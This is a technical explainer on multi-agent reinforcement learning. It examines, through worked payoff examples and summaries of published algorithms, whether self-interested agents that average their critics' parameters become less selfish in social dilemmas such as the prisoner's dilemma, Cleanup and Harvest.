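# Sharing a critic across self-interested reinforcement-learning agents: whether federated value functions curb selfish behaviour

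## Background: critics, federated learning and social dilemmas

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Many of its methods divide the agent into an actor and a critic. The actor, or policy, chooses the actions. The critic, or value function, estimates how much future reward the agent can expect, and the actor learns from those estimates. Agents that learn at the same time can pool what their critics have learnt without pooling their raw data. Each agent sends out its critic's parameters, the numbers that define its neural network, and all the agents carry on from an average. A federated critic is one whose parameters the agents repeatedly average in this way.

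The usual reasons for averaging are faster learning and privacy. But the agents often compete for something, such as a radio band or a road, and each may do best with a selfish policy, meaning one that raises its own reward by less than it lowers the others' combined reward. An averaged critic reflects what happened to every agent. Whether an agent with such a critic will take the others into account depends on how critics work and what the agents share.

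### How an actor-critic agent learns

At each step the agent observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. Its goal is to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

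The state value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its current policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and then follows its policy. The difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the advantage of the action, which measures how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in that state.

Nobody hands the agent these values, so the critic has to learn them. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out a simple version of the whole procedure, advantage actor-critic (A2C). After every step there are two estimates of the same quantity. V(s) dates from before the action. The sum r + γV(s′) dates from after it and contains one real reward, so it is slightly better informed. The gap between them is the temporal-difference error:

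δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose that V(s) is 10, that the action brings a reward of 1, and that it leads to a state with an estimated value of 12. With γ = 0.9 the error is 1 + 10.8 − 10 = 1.8, so the step went better than expected. The algorithm now makes two adjustments. It changes the critic's parameters w so that V(s) moves up towards 11.8, and it changes the actor's parameters θ so that the same action becomes more likely the next time the agent is in s:

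w ← w + η₁ δ ∇V(s)

θ ← θ + η₂ δ ∇log π(a|s)

Here η₁ and η₂ are step sizes, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a. Murphy's version also discounts the actor's steps more heavily later in the episode. A negative error reverses the direction of both updates. Since δ is a one-sample estimate of the advantage, the actor gradually becomes more likely to choose actions with a positive advantage.

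The critic enters δ twice, as V(s′) and as −V(s). The term −V(s) is a baseline that does not depend on the action, so changing it affects how noisy the actor's updates are but not their average direction. V(s′) matters more because the action helps determine which s′ the agent reaches. If the critic overrates the states that a bad action leads to, the actor will learn that action. An agent can rely less on its critic by counting several real rewards before using an estimate, but this makes its updates noisier. An actor that learns directly from an estimate of Q(s, a) cannot reduce its reliance this way. So if averaging critics changes how agents behave, it does so by changing how they rate the consequences of their actions.

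### Federated and gossip averaging

In federated reinforcement learning, as Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, each agent trains on its own experience for a while and then sends its parameters to a server. The server averages them and sends the result back, and the next round starts from there. The average is usually a weighted mean,

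w̄ = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_N w_N,

where the weights p add up to one. They may be equal, or larger for agents with more data.

Gossip averaging does without the server. Each agent averages only with its neighbours in a communication network, and a mixing matrix C records the weights:

wᵢ ← Σⱼ cᵢⱼ wⱼ

The entry cᵢⱼ is zero unless i and j are neighbours (or the same agent), and each row adds up to one. For example, three agents in a line might have critics with a single parameter each, with values 2, 4 and 9. A server with equal weights would set all three to 5 in one step. With gossip, each end agent might put two thirds of the weight on its own value and one third on the middle agent's, while the middle agent weights all three equally. After one round the values are about 2.7, 5 and 7.3, and after two they are about 3.4, 5 and 6.6. They also approach 5, because the columns of this matrix add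 up to one as well, which keeps the mean unchanged. In practice the agents go on learning between rounds, so the average keeps changing and the critics seldom agree exactly.

In federated reinforcement learning, agents share parameters, or sometimes gradients (the proposed changes to them), but keep their observations, actions and rewards local. With a federated critic in the strict sense, each agent also keeps its actor local, although many federated methods average the policy as well. This gives the agents partial privacy, since no individual reward leaves the agent that collected it. But each agent fitted its critic to its own rewards, so the shared parameters still contain some information about them.

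Cheruiyot and colleagues divide their subject into federated learning through a coordinator, decentralised learning among peers, and noncooperative learning, where each agent has its own reward function that depends on every agent's actions. Self-interested agents with a federated critic combine the first and third categories, since they train a critic together while each pursues its own reward.

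### Social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does. The standard simple example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a version in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two players who both reason this way get 1 each instead of 3.

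*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives a general test for social dilemmas based on four payoffs. R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. A game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R (greed) and P > S (fear) holds. The prisoner's dilemma has both greed and fear. Because either is enough, the test also includes games in which nobody gains by betraying a cooperator and the only obstacle is the risk of cooperating alone. Those games are problems of trust more than of selfishness, and greed is the harder case for a shared critic to help with.

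Most real conflicts involve a series of choices rather than a single choice between two moves. In a sequential social dilemma, cooperation and defection are policies carried out over hundreds of steps, and R, P, T and S are the long-run returns of those policies. Researchers estimate these returns by fixing the policies and averaging over many simulated episodes.

Two sequential dilemmas about collecting apples recur in this literature. One of them, Cleanup, is a public goods problem. Players earn reward by collecting apples, but apples grow only if a nearby river stays clean, and cleaning it earns nothing. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which the river starts out so dirty that there are no apples. Someone has to clean it before anyone can collect apples, but each player is better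 off if another player does the cleaning.

Harvest is a common-resource dilemma, included as Commons Harvest in *SocialJax*, a suite of fast simulated dilemmas by Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025). Apples grow back with a probability that depends on how many are left nearby, so players must leave at least one apple in a patch if they want more to grow there. In the open variant, everyone can reach every patch. In the closed variant, the patches are in rooms with a single entrance, and a player can guard a room by zapping intruders with a beam. Because an agent's return does not fully show how it behaved, Guo and colleagues also count the river tiles that agents clean in Cleanup and the apples left standing in Harvest.

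Cleanup requires an agent to work for others, whereas Harvest requires it to hold back, and an agent that overharvests later bears part of the damage itself. An agent with a poor critic may therefore strip a patch because it underestimates future rewards. A better critic would correct this error without making the agent any less self-interested. If more apples remained in Harvest after agents began sharing critics, that would be weak evidence that they had become less selfish.

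### Sharing experience, information or reward

An agent in Cleanup can walk to the river or stay among the apples. If it has a federated critic, its estimate of the value of a trip to the river draws on trips that other agents made. The quantity that the resulting average measures depends on how the critic's input describes the situation. Sharing the critic does not change any agent's reward.

During training, a centralised critic receives the observations or actions of all agents, so its estimates can reflect that two others are already cleaning and that a third would add little. The actors still use only their own local observations, and they don't need the critic once training ends. This arrangement is called centralised training with decentralised execution. Although the critic uses information from every agent, it may predict only one agent's reward. Du and colleagues point out that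 one critic is enough when all agents receive the same team reward, but that agents with private rewards need a critic each. Kong and colleagues object that self-interested agents would be unlikely to give a central controller so much information, which is one reason to exchange parameters instead.

Sharing a reward changes an agent's objective by replacing its own reward with a team reward, the sum or average of all the agents' rewards. The agent at the river is then rewarded for every apple that anyone eats, and cleaning can become its best policy. Rewards can also be shared partially. In reward exchange, one of the methods that Guo and colleagues include, each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Each agent receives only its own reward when s = 1, and all of them receive the average when s = 1/n.

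Many of the experiments use two algorithms based on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that discourages large policy changes in a single update. In independent PPO (IPPO), each agent runs PPO on its own and treats the others as part of the environment. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) adds a centralised critic.

Cooperation credited to a shared critic may instead come from a shared reward. Guo and colleagues write that MAPPO's centralised value function helps to encourage prosocial behaviour, but Du and colleagues describe MAPPO as a method for agents that already share rewards. If a MAPPO team outperforms independent learners in a social dilemma, we therefore need to know which reward it trained on before crediting the critic. *SocialJax* offers a cleaner comparison between two variants of IPPO. One uses individual rewards, which Guo and colleagues expect to produce selfish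 agents, and the other uses a common reward, which they expect to produce cooperative ones. Agents in both variants share one policy network by default, so sharing parameters, even the actor's, evidently does not align the agents' interests.

The confusion can also arise with federated critics. In the 2018 networked actor-critic algorithm, agents with private rewards average their critics, but the stated objective is to maximize the average reward of the whole network.

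### Why independent learners often defect

Kong and colleagues trained separate A2C agents in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where the same two players meet repeatedly. Each episode had 100 rounds, and the agents could see what both had done in the previous round, so they could have rewarded cooperation and punished defection. They settled on defection and earned 0 per round, when they could have earned 1 by both cooperating. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that agents that remember the whole episode also collapsed into mutual defection when two learners trained only against each other. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an earlier case from the 2018 work on LOLA, a method in which each agent takes account of how its actions will change what its opponent learns. Trained agents had kept defecting in this game,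 and the researchers were surprised when LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and defects only in response to defection.

The pattern is common but not universal. Garrido-Merchán shows how much the outcome depends on memory and patience. A policy that ignores the past can sustain only defection, but one with memory can follow the grim trigger rule, which is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect for ever. With the payoffs above, cooperating against such a player is worth 3/(1 − γ), while defecting is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever γ is 1/2 or more. At γ = 0.4 defection wins by 5.67 to 5, and at γ = 0.6 cooperation wins by 7.5 to 6.5. A researcher can therefore make cooperation rational just by raising the discount factor. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement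 learning paradigm* (2026) similarly reports that two reinforcement learners end in high cooperation, low cooperation or full defection depending on the learning rate and the discount factor.

An agent's opponents during training also affect whether it learns to cooperate. Weis and colleagues had their learners play half of their episodes against fixed strategies drawn at random, without telling them whom they faced. The learners converged to cooperation, although each still maximised its own reward. Weis and colleagues argue, with good support from their experiments, that an agent that must work out its opponent during play becomes adaptable and therefore open to extortion. In their account, two agents that try to extort each other push each other towards cooperating. When the researchers told the agents whom they were playing, defection returned.

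Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, got cooperation from an even smaller change, varying the learning rate across agents. They simulated 2,500 selfish learners, each adjusting how likely it was to cooperate after the other player cooperated and after the other player defected. When all the learners had the same learning rate, the population ended in unconditional defection. Varying the rates brought it close to generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and forgives some defections, and the population earned nearly the best possible collective payoff, because slow learners kept reciprocating long enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

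None of these routes to cooperation involves a shared reward or an averaged critic. To attribute an increase in cooperation to a federated critic, an experiment must therefore hold memory, discount factor, training partners and learning rates fixed.

This report examines agents that each keep their own actor, data and reward, and average only their critics. Agent i's objective is still the expected value of its own return, rᵢ,₀ + γrᵢ,₁ + γ²rᵢ,₂ + …, because averaging the critics doesn't change its reward function. But its actor is trained using the critic's estimate of that value, which now also depends on other agents' experience. The question is whether sharing the critic changes a selfish agent's best policy, or only its estimate of which policy is best.

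## What averaging critics does to an agent's incentives

Sharing a critic leaves an agent's rewards unchanged, so the policy that earns it the most against given opponents stays the same, but the agent may learn a different policy. Whether it does depends on what the critic's input describes, and on whether the actor learns from the critic's estimate alone or adds its own immediate reward to it. Two small games, invented as illustrations rather than run as experiments, show how.

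The first game is the prisoner's dilemma used above, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, played once by players A and B.

### An averaged baseline

Suppose the players average only their state values. A single round has no next state, so the temporal-difference error is r − V and the critic serves only as a baseline. If A currently always defects and B always cooperates, A's critic has learnt a value of 5 and B's a value of 0, so the average is 2.5. Before averaging, B's error was 0 when it cooperated and would have been 1 if it had defected. After averaging, these errors are −2.5 and −1.5. Both have fallen by 2.5, so B's error is still 1 higher for defecting than for cooperating.

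The same cancellation occurs when the players choose at random. Let p be the probability that a player cooperates, r_C and r_D its rewards for cooperating and defecting, and b the baseline. The actor's update uses the slope of the log-probability of the chosen move, which is 1/p for cooperating and −1/(1 − p) for defecting. On average, p therefore moves in proportion to

p · (1/p) · (r_C − b) − (1 − p) · (1/(1 − p)) · (r_D − b) = r_C − r_D

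The baseline cancels, leaving a payoff difference between cooperating and defecting of 3 − 5 = −2 against a cooperator and 0 − 1 = −1 against a defector, so the probability of cooperating falls in both cases.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) prove a more general version in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*. Any term that depends on the state and the other agents' actions, but not on the agent's own action, adds nothing to the expected update. So even a baseline that fully accounted for the partner's move would leave the incentive to defect unchanged. An averaged baseline can still make learning noisier. B can earn only 0 or 1 against a defector, so with a baseline of 2.5 both moves fall below the baseline, and whichever one B tries becomes less likely for a while.

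### Own-view and joint-state critics

The critic has more influence when the actor learns from action values, because these differ between cooperating and defecting. Averaging action values across agents can have opposite effects depending on how the critic's input is laid out.

An own-view critic describes the situation from the position of the agent that uses it, so in this game its input is "my move, the other player's move". A and B have each learnt from their own experience that defecting against a cooperator is worth 5, so the average is also 5. The other three entries also agree, so the averaged critic is the same payoff table that each player already had, and defection still has the higher payoff. Averaging only makes the estimates more accurate sooner. It might speed up defection, since a player that has never tried to exploit a cooperator now gets the value of doing so from players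 that have.

A joint-state critic receives the same description of the whole situation for every agent, in this case "A's move, B's move". The two players get different rewards for the same input, and averaging their critics blends those rewards.

| Moves | A's reward | B's reward | Averaged joint-state value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
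| A cooperates, B defects | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If B cooperates, A's critic now gives 3 for cooperating and 2.5 for defecting. If B defects, it gives 2.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Cooperation has the higher value whatever B does, and the same holds for B. The expected update to the probability of cooperating is now proportional to +0.5 or +1.5, instead of −2 or −1. Neither agent has transferred any reward to the other, and A would still earn more by defecting, but A's actor no longer learns from an estimate of A's own return.

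This requires both averaging and a joint input. If A trains a joint-state critic on its own reward and does not average it, the critic still gives 5 for exploiting B. The well-known algorithm MADDPG works this way. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) describes each agent as having a critic that takes in all agents' observations and actions, while the agent's objective is its own expected reward. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) points out more generally that baselines and centralised critics leave each agent optimising its own return, which in a social dilemma still conflicts with the group's welfare. To get the cooperators and defectors they needed to confirm that their games were social dilemmas, Guo and colleagues relied on the contrast between common and individual rewards, not on the critic.

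Programmers often add a label to the critic's input that identifies the agent being evaluated, and this can undo the blending. With such a label, a joint-state critic can learn a value of 5 for A and 0 for B after the same moves, which effectively makes it an own-view critic. The layout of the critic's input is therefore one of the first things to check in experiments where agents keep their own rewards, such as those on a carbon market and on road traffic.

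An own-view critic contains information about the partner's loss, but the agent has to look it up from the partner's position. If A defects while B cooperates, B is cooperating with a defector, which A's own table values at 0. Adding the values of the two positions gives 3 + 3 = 6 for cooperating and 5 + 0 = 5 for defecting, so cooperating scores higher, as it does with joint states. This works only because both players have the same payoffs.

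Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) built a learning method on this idea in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it, together with its own critic, to what it sees happening to the others. The resulting score is the value agent i places on being in agent j's position, which may differ from the value j places on it. In one version, the agent adds its scores for the others to its own advantage when it updates its actor, and leaves its reward and critic unchanged.

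They tested it in Escape Room, among other games. With five agents, at least three have to pull a lever at once, each losing 1, before any agents at the door can leave and earn 10 each. The best possible total is 17. Independent PPO learners never learnt to pull the lever and earned nothing, while agents that added the others' average score reached 17. In Harvest, such agents earned twice the collective return of plain PPO and ate their apples about four times as late on average. When an agent stripped a patch, its critic gave lower values to the other agents' positions, which reduced the credit for that action.

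In these experiments the agents shared no critics, parameters or rewards. The plain PPO agents also had own-view critics, yet they rarely cleaned the river in Cleanup. The difference came from adding a term to the actor's update, which averaging own-view critics does not do. This term counted the other agents' outcomes and depended on the agent's own action. Mohamed and colleagues emphasise the second condition, because without it the term would be just another baseline.

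### Why the average is the mean reward

The 2.5 in the table follows from the way critics learn. A critic reduces its squared error, the squared gap between its estimate and the reward that follows. Let q be the shared estimate for the case in which A defects and B cooperates. The players' summed squared error is

(q − 5)² + (q − 0)² = 2(q − 2.5)² + 12.5

The 12.5 does not depend on q, so the best estimate is 2.5. For N agents with rewards rᵢ and mean reward r̄, the identity is

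Σᵢ (q − rᵢ)² = N(q − r̄)² + Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)²

Again, the last sum does not involve q, so fitting one estimate to everyone's private rewards gives the same answer as fitting it to the mean reward, even if no agent learns what another received. Zhang and colleagues use this identity in an algorithm for agents that average with their neighbours.

In a game with more than one step, each agent fits the shared critic to rᵢ + γQ(s′, a′) instead of rᵢ alone. The mean of these targets is r̄ + γQ(s′, a′), so the critic learns the long-run value of the mean reward.

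Federated agents average parameters, not errors, but the result is similar. Suppose that all agents start a round with parameters w̄ and that each takes one step of size η down the gradient of its own error Lᵢ. The average of their new parameters is

w̄ − η · (1/N) Σᵢ ∇Lᵢ

which is a single step down the gradient of the mean error. If the agents take many steps between rounds, this is exact only in special cases, and a neural network can end up some way from the mean reward. The agents also need data on the same inputs. If A's experience supplies most of the data on some state, the shared estimate there will lie closer to A's reward.

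Unequal weights have the same effect. Suppose a server follows the routine practice of weighting agents by how much data they have collected, and gives A a weight of 0.75 because it has three times as much as B. The shared value is still 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, but it is 3.75 when only A defects and 1.25 when only B does. A does better by defecting against a cooperator (3.75 instead of 3), while B does better by cooperating whatever A does. The shared critic therefore trains A to defect and B to cooperate, which earns A 5 and B nothing.

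The limits on these weights match a known result about sharing rewards. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) asked how much of its own reward each player can keep if cooperation is to remain the best move whatever the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma where exploiting a cooperator pays 5, the limit is 3/5, because a player that keeps a share s gets 5s from defecting against a cooperator and 3 from cooperating. In a slightly milder version, where exploiting a cooperator pays 4, the limit is 3/4. Willis and colleagues show that 1/n in a group of n, which amounts to a team reward, is always a small enough share in a social dilemma as they define it. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the argument to games of many steps. A joint-state critic averaged with equal weights corresponds to a share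 of 1/n, so in principle it blends interests as fully as any of these dilemmas requires.

Their definition is narrower than the four-payoff test of Du and colleagues, though, because it requires each additional cooperator to raise the total reward, whatever the others do. Suppose the payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting a cooperator and −3 for being exploited. This game passes the four-payoff test but doesn't meet the narrower definition, because the mean reward falls from 1 to 0.5 when one of two defectors cooperates. An averaged joint-state critic therefore favours cooperating with a cooperator (3 against 0.5) but defecting against a defector (1 against 0.5). Averaging removes the incentive to exploit a cooperator, but the players still have to trust each other, and two players who start out defecting have no reason to stop.

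### Sharing only the future

So far the shared critic has covered the whole consequence of a move, including the immediate reward. Many algorithms, including PPO, use a critic of states instead, and each agent adds its own reward to the critic's estimate of what follows:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γV̄(s′) − V̄(s)

Here V̄ is the averaged joint-state value. The agent's immediate reward is private, but its estimate of future returns is a group average. Even a centralised critic may be only a joint-state value function. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) classes MAPPO as an independent algorithm because its critic depends on the agents' joint observations and not on their joint actions.

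The second illustration is a commons with three agents and a discount factor so close to 1 that we can ignore it. Taking from the commons earns an agent 2 now. Later it costs the taker 1 and each of the other two agents 2. Leaving the commons alone earns and costs nothing. There are three ways to value taking:

- With its own reward throughout, the agent gets 2 − 1 = +1, so it takes.
- With its own immediate reward and a shared future, it gets 2 − (1 + 2 + 2)/3 = +0.33, so it still takes.
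- With the team reward throughout, here the average, it gets (2 − 1 − 2 − 2)/3 = −1, so it leaves the commons alone.

The shared critic has weakened the incentive to take but not reversed it, because the agent counts its whole gain but only a third of the total damage. A larger group would not help. If every other agent loses 2, the mean later loss among N agents is 2 − 1/N, so taking always leaves a net gain of 1/N.

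In general, let g be the taker's immediate gain and H the total later loss to everyone, including the taker. If nobody else gains or loses anything immediately, taking harms the group when g < γH. An agent with its own immediate reward and a shared future refrains only when

g < γH/N

that is, when its immediate gain is smaller than the average discounted loss per agent. Between these two thresholds lie actions that harm the group and that the agent learns anyway. The table compares the original commons with three variants.

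| Later consequences of taking | Own reward | Own reward now, shared future | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taker loses 1, the others 2 each | +1 | +0.33 | −1 |
| Taker loses 1, the others 3 each | +1 | −0.33 | −1.67 |
| Taker loses 1, the others 2 each, and the gain of 2 also arrives later | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Taker loses 3, the others nothing | −1 | +1 | −0.33 |

In the second row, the mean loss of 7/3 exceeds the gain of 2, so the shared critic deters an agent that would otherwise have chosen to take. In the third row, the damage is the same as in the original, but the gain arrives a step later, for instance because an agent has to carry an apple home before it counts. The shared critic then averages the gain as well as the damage, and leads to the same choice as the team reward. Whether a shared state value restrains an agent can therefore depend on when the reward arrives.

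The last row shows a case where sharing critics does harm. An agent that bears the full cost of overharvesting would hold back out of self-interest. Once it shares its critic, it counts only a third of that cost and overharvests, which leaves both it and the group worse off. Harvest partly resembles this case, because an agent that strips a patch has less to harvest later, so sharing critics could in principle make outcomes worse there too.

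A shared critic also has less influence on an agent that relies more on real rewards to estimate its advantage. PPO usually uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which blends real rewards with the critic's estimates according to a setting λ. A consequence k steps away has weight λᵏ through the agent's own reward and 1 − λᵏ through the critic. With the common value λ = 0.95 and a loss that falls ten steps later, about 60 per cent of the weight is on the agent's own loss of 1 and 40 per cent is on the mean loss of 1.67. Taking is then worth about +0.73, compared with +0.33 if the agent relies on the critic after a single step.

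Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent cannot estimate the team's gradient from its own reward and a shared state value, because its reward is not a sample of the mean reward. In one of their algorithms, the agents therefore also learn a shared estimate of the mean reward. Averaged joint-state action values also avoid the problem, because they already include the immediate reward. In the original commons, they would give −1.

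### Centralised and decentralised critics compared

Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, examined centralised critics' reputation for encouraging cooperation in tasks where all agents receive the same reward but each sees only part of the situation. They compared training decentralised actors with a centralised critic, which uses every agent's history of observations and actions, and with decentralised critics, which each use only one agent's history. They proved that the two kinds of critic give the actors the same policy gradient on average, provided that the critics have converged to the true values of the current policies and that the actors have the same form.

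The proof rests on one relation. Let hᵢ and aᵢ be agent i's history and action, and h and a those of all agents together. After convergence,

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[Q(h, a) | hᵢ, aᵢ]

The decentralised value is the centralised value averaged over what the other agents may have seen and done. A decentralised critic does this averaging while it learns. With a centralised critic, the averaging happens later, over many updates of the actor, because the actor cannot condition its choice on information it lacks.

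The paper's example is the Climb Game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions. They earn 11, the best possible result, if both choose the first action, but −30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. When the partner chooses at random, the first action is worth (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3. The third is worth 3.7 to one agent and 1.7 to the other, so both drift towards it and end up earning 5. A centralised critic represents the 11 correctly, but it also returns −30 and 0 just as often, so the actor's average update is the same as with a decentralised critic. In 50 runs of each method, both methods ended at 5, while a single controller that chose both actions found the 11.

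The paper also proves that a centralised critic's gradient has at least as much variance as a decentralised critic's. In its Morning Game, cereal with milk earns 3 and cereal with vodka earns nothing. If the partner picks the drink at random, a decentralised critic values cereal at 1.5, while a centralised critic returns 3 or 0 depending on the drink. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) qualifies this result. A centralised critic can reduce the variance if the algorithm uses it to take an expectation over the other players' actions instead of plugging in the actions they chose. A decentralised critic has already done this averaging.

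In practice, critics do not fully converge, and a centralised critic then has the advantage of steadier learning targets. It can tell the partner's actions apart, whereas a decentralised critic averages over partners whose policies keep changing. However, Lyu and colleagues found that the two kinds of critic performed similarly in most of their test tasks, and that learning was less stable with the centralised critic in several others. In a task where agents must catch a moving target simultaneously, the centralised critic fell further behind as the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12.

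*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to critics that receive the true state of the environment, which the agents cannot observe. A critic that receives only the state can bias the gradient, because the same state may occur when the agents are well informed and when they have no information. In one example, two agents can listen for a tiger before each opens one of two doors. Under a policy of listening twice and then opening a door, the state-based critic assigns listening a value of −18.2 wherever the tiger is and whatever the agents have heard. For agents that have both heard the tiger on the left twice, the value given in the paper is almost 20. A critic that receives both the state and the agents' histories avoids this bias but has at least as much variance as one that receives only the histories. It nevertheless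 did well in the experiments, because it was easier to train accurately.

A simple way to give every agent the same input is to use a joint-state critic, which takes in the state of the environment. If the agents see only part of that state, averaging their critics can bias their learning for reasons unrelated to selfishness.

Both papers concern cooperative tasks. The failures to cooperate they report are failures to coordinate, as in the Climb Game, where neither agent can gain at the other's expense. Part of the 2021 result still applies to agents with different rewards. Averaged over the partner's actions, the centralised critic's values equal the decentralised critic's for any reward, as long as both critics estimate the same one. Suppose that a partner in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates half the time. A decentralised critic trained on the agent's own reward gives 1.5 for cooperating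 and 3 for defecting. A centralised critic trained on that reward gives 3 or 0 for cooperating and 5 or 1 for defecting, depending on what the partner does. These values also average to 1.5 and 3, so the extra information during training gives a selfish agent no reason to cooperate.

When agents share a team reward, every agent's gradient climbs the same function, so Lyu and colleagues can describe the end point of learning as a local optimum. Such guarantees do not carry over to agents with different rewards, because one agent's improvement may be another's loss and there may be no common function to climb.

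The theorem also does not show that averaging critics leaves selfish incentives unchanged, because averaging can change the reward that a critic estimates. Against the same partner, an averaged joint-state critic gives 2.75 for cooperating and 1.75 for defecting. A decentralised critic would give the same values only if its agent trained it on the mean reward.

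## Networked agents with private rewards who average their critics

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues published two algorithms that deliberately use averaged joint-state critics. Several agents act in one environment, and each can exchange messages only with its current neighbours in a communication network whose links may change from step to step. Every agent sees the full state and, after each step, the other agents' actions, but not their rewards. Zhang and colleagues had in mind sensor networks, power grids and teams of unmanned vehicles, where a central controller may be too costly or may not exist.

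The agents have one goal in common, which is to maximise the long-run average of r̄, the mean of their rewards at each step:

J = lim (1/T) · E[r̄₁ + r̄₂ + … + r̄_T]

There is no discount factor, so values are measured relative to J. Q(s, a) adds up how far the mean rewards lie above or below J after the agents jointly take actions a in state s.

Each agent chooses its action independently once it has seen the state. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that agent i can find its own part of the gradient of J by averaging

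Aᵢ(s, a) · ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ|s), where Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b|s) Q(s, b, a₋ᵢ)

Here a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions. The sum is the value agent i could expect if it redrew its own action while the others kept theirs. Agent i knows its own policy, so it lacks only Q, which depends on everyone's rewards. It estimates Q by averaging critics.

### One round of the first algorithm

Each agent keeps the parameters θᵢ of its actor, the parameters ωᵢ of its critic and a running average μᵢ of its own reward. A round goes as follows:

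1. The agent receives its reward rᵢ, updates μᵢ and sees the new state s′. It chooses its next action and sees what the others chose, which gives the joint action a′.
2. It computes a temporal-difference error from its own reward, δᵢ = rᵢ − μᵢ + Q(s′, a′; ωᵢ) − Q(s, a; ωᵢ), and adjusts its critic to ω̃ᵢ = ωᵢ + β δᵢ ∇Q(s, a; ωᵢ), where β is a step size.
3. It sends ω̃ᵢ to its neighbours and receives theirs.
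4. It replaces its critic with the weighted average, ωᵢ ← Σⱼ cᵢⱼ ω̃ⱼ.
5. It computes Aᵢ from the critic and moves its actor's parameters by a small step along Aᵢ ∇log πᵢ.

In the published listing, the actor updates just before the exchange, using the critic from the end of the previous round. This makes little difference when the steps are small.

Suppose two agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma from the previous sections, without memory. Every entry in their critics starts at 0, both running averages are 2 and the step size is 0.1. A defects and B cooperates. A's error is 5 − 2 = 3 and B's is 0 − 2 = −2, so A raises its entry for this pair of moves to 0.3 and B lowers its entry to −0.2. After averaging with equal weights, both entries are 0.05. A single critic trained on the mean reward of 2.5 would have made the same adjustment. After many rounds, the entry for mutual cooperation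 settles 0.5 above the entry for exploitation. If A cooperates half the time, its advantage from defecting against a cooperator is −0.25, whereas it would have been +1 with a critic trained on A's reward alone.

The agents never send their rewards or policies, which Zhang and colleagues regard as protecting the agents' privacy, but this protection is weak in a small network. Both agents in the example start the round with the same critic, so when B receives the value 0.3, it can divide by the step size and work out that A's reward was 3 above A's running average. In a larger network, the critics usually differ a little at the start of a round, so the same calculation gives only a rough estimate.

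### Adding an estimate of the team reward

The second algorithm replaces action values with state values V(s), so an agent no longer has to wait for everyone's next action before it can update. On average, r̄ − J + V(s′) − V(s) equals the advantage of the joint action, but agent i observes its own reward rᵢ, not the average r̄.

This does not matter for the critic, because averaging the critics also averages the errors used to update them. But each agent keeps its own actor, so if agent i used its own temporal-difference error, the gap between rᵢ and r̄ would directly affect its policy. That gap depends on the agent's own action, so it does not cancel as a baseline would. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents would still learn to defect, as they did with an averaged baseline.

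Each agent therefore also learns a function R̄(s, a; λᵢ) that predicts the mean reward. It moves the prediction towards its own reward,

λ̃ᵢ = λᵢ + β (rᵢ − R̄(s, a; λᵢ)) ∇R̄(s, a; λᵢ)

and then averages λ̃ᵢ with its neighbours. Because of the squared-error identity in the previous section, the averaged prediction approaches the mean reward. The agents average their values of μ as well, which they do not do in the first algorithm. The actor then learns from

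δ̃ᵢ = R̄(s, a; λᵢ) − μᵢ + V(s′; vᵢ) − V(s; vᵢ)

where vᵢ are the parameters of agent i's state-value critic. The agent's own reward no longer appears directly in its actor's update. It counts only through its contribution to the shared estimates, on the same terms as everyone else's reward.

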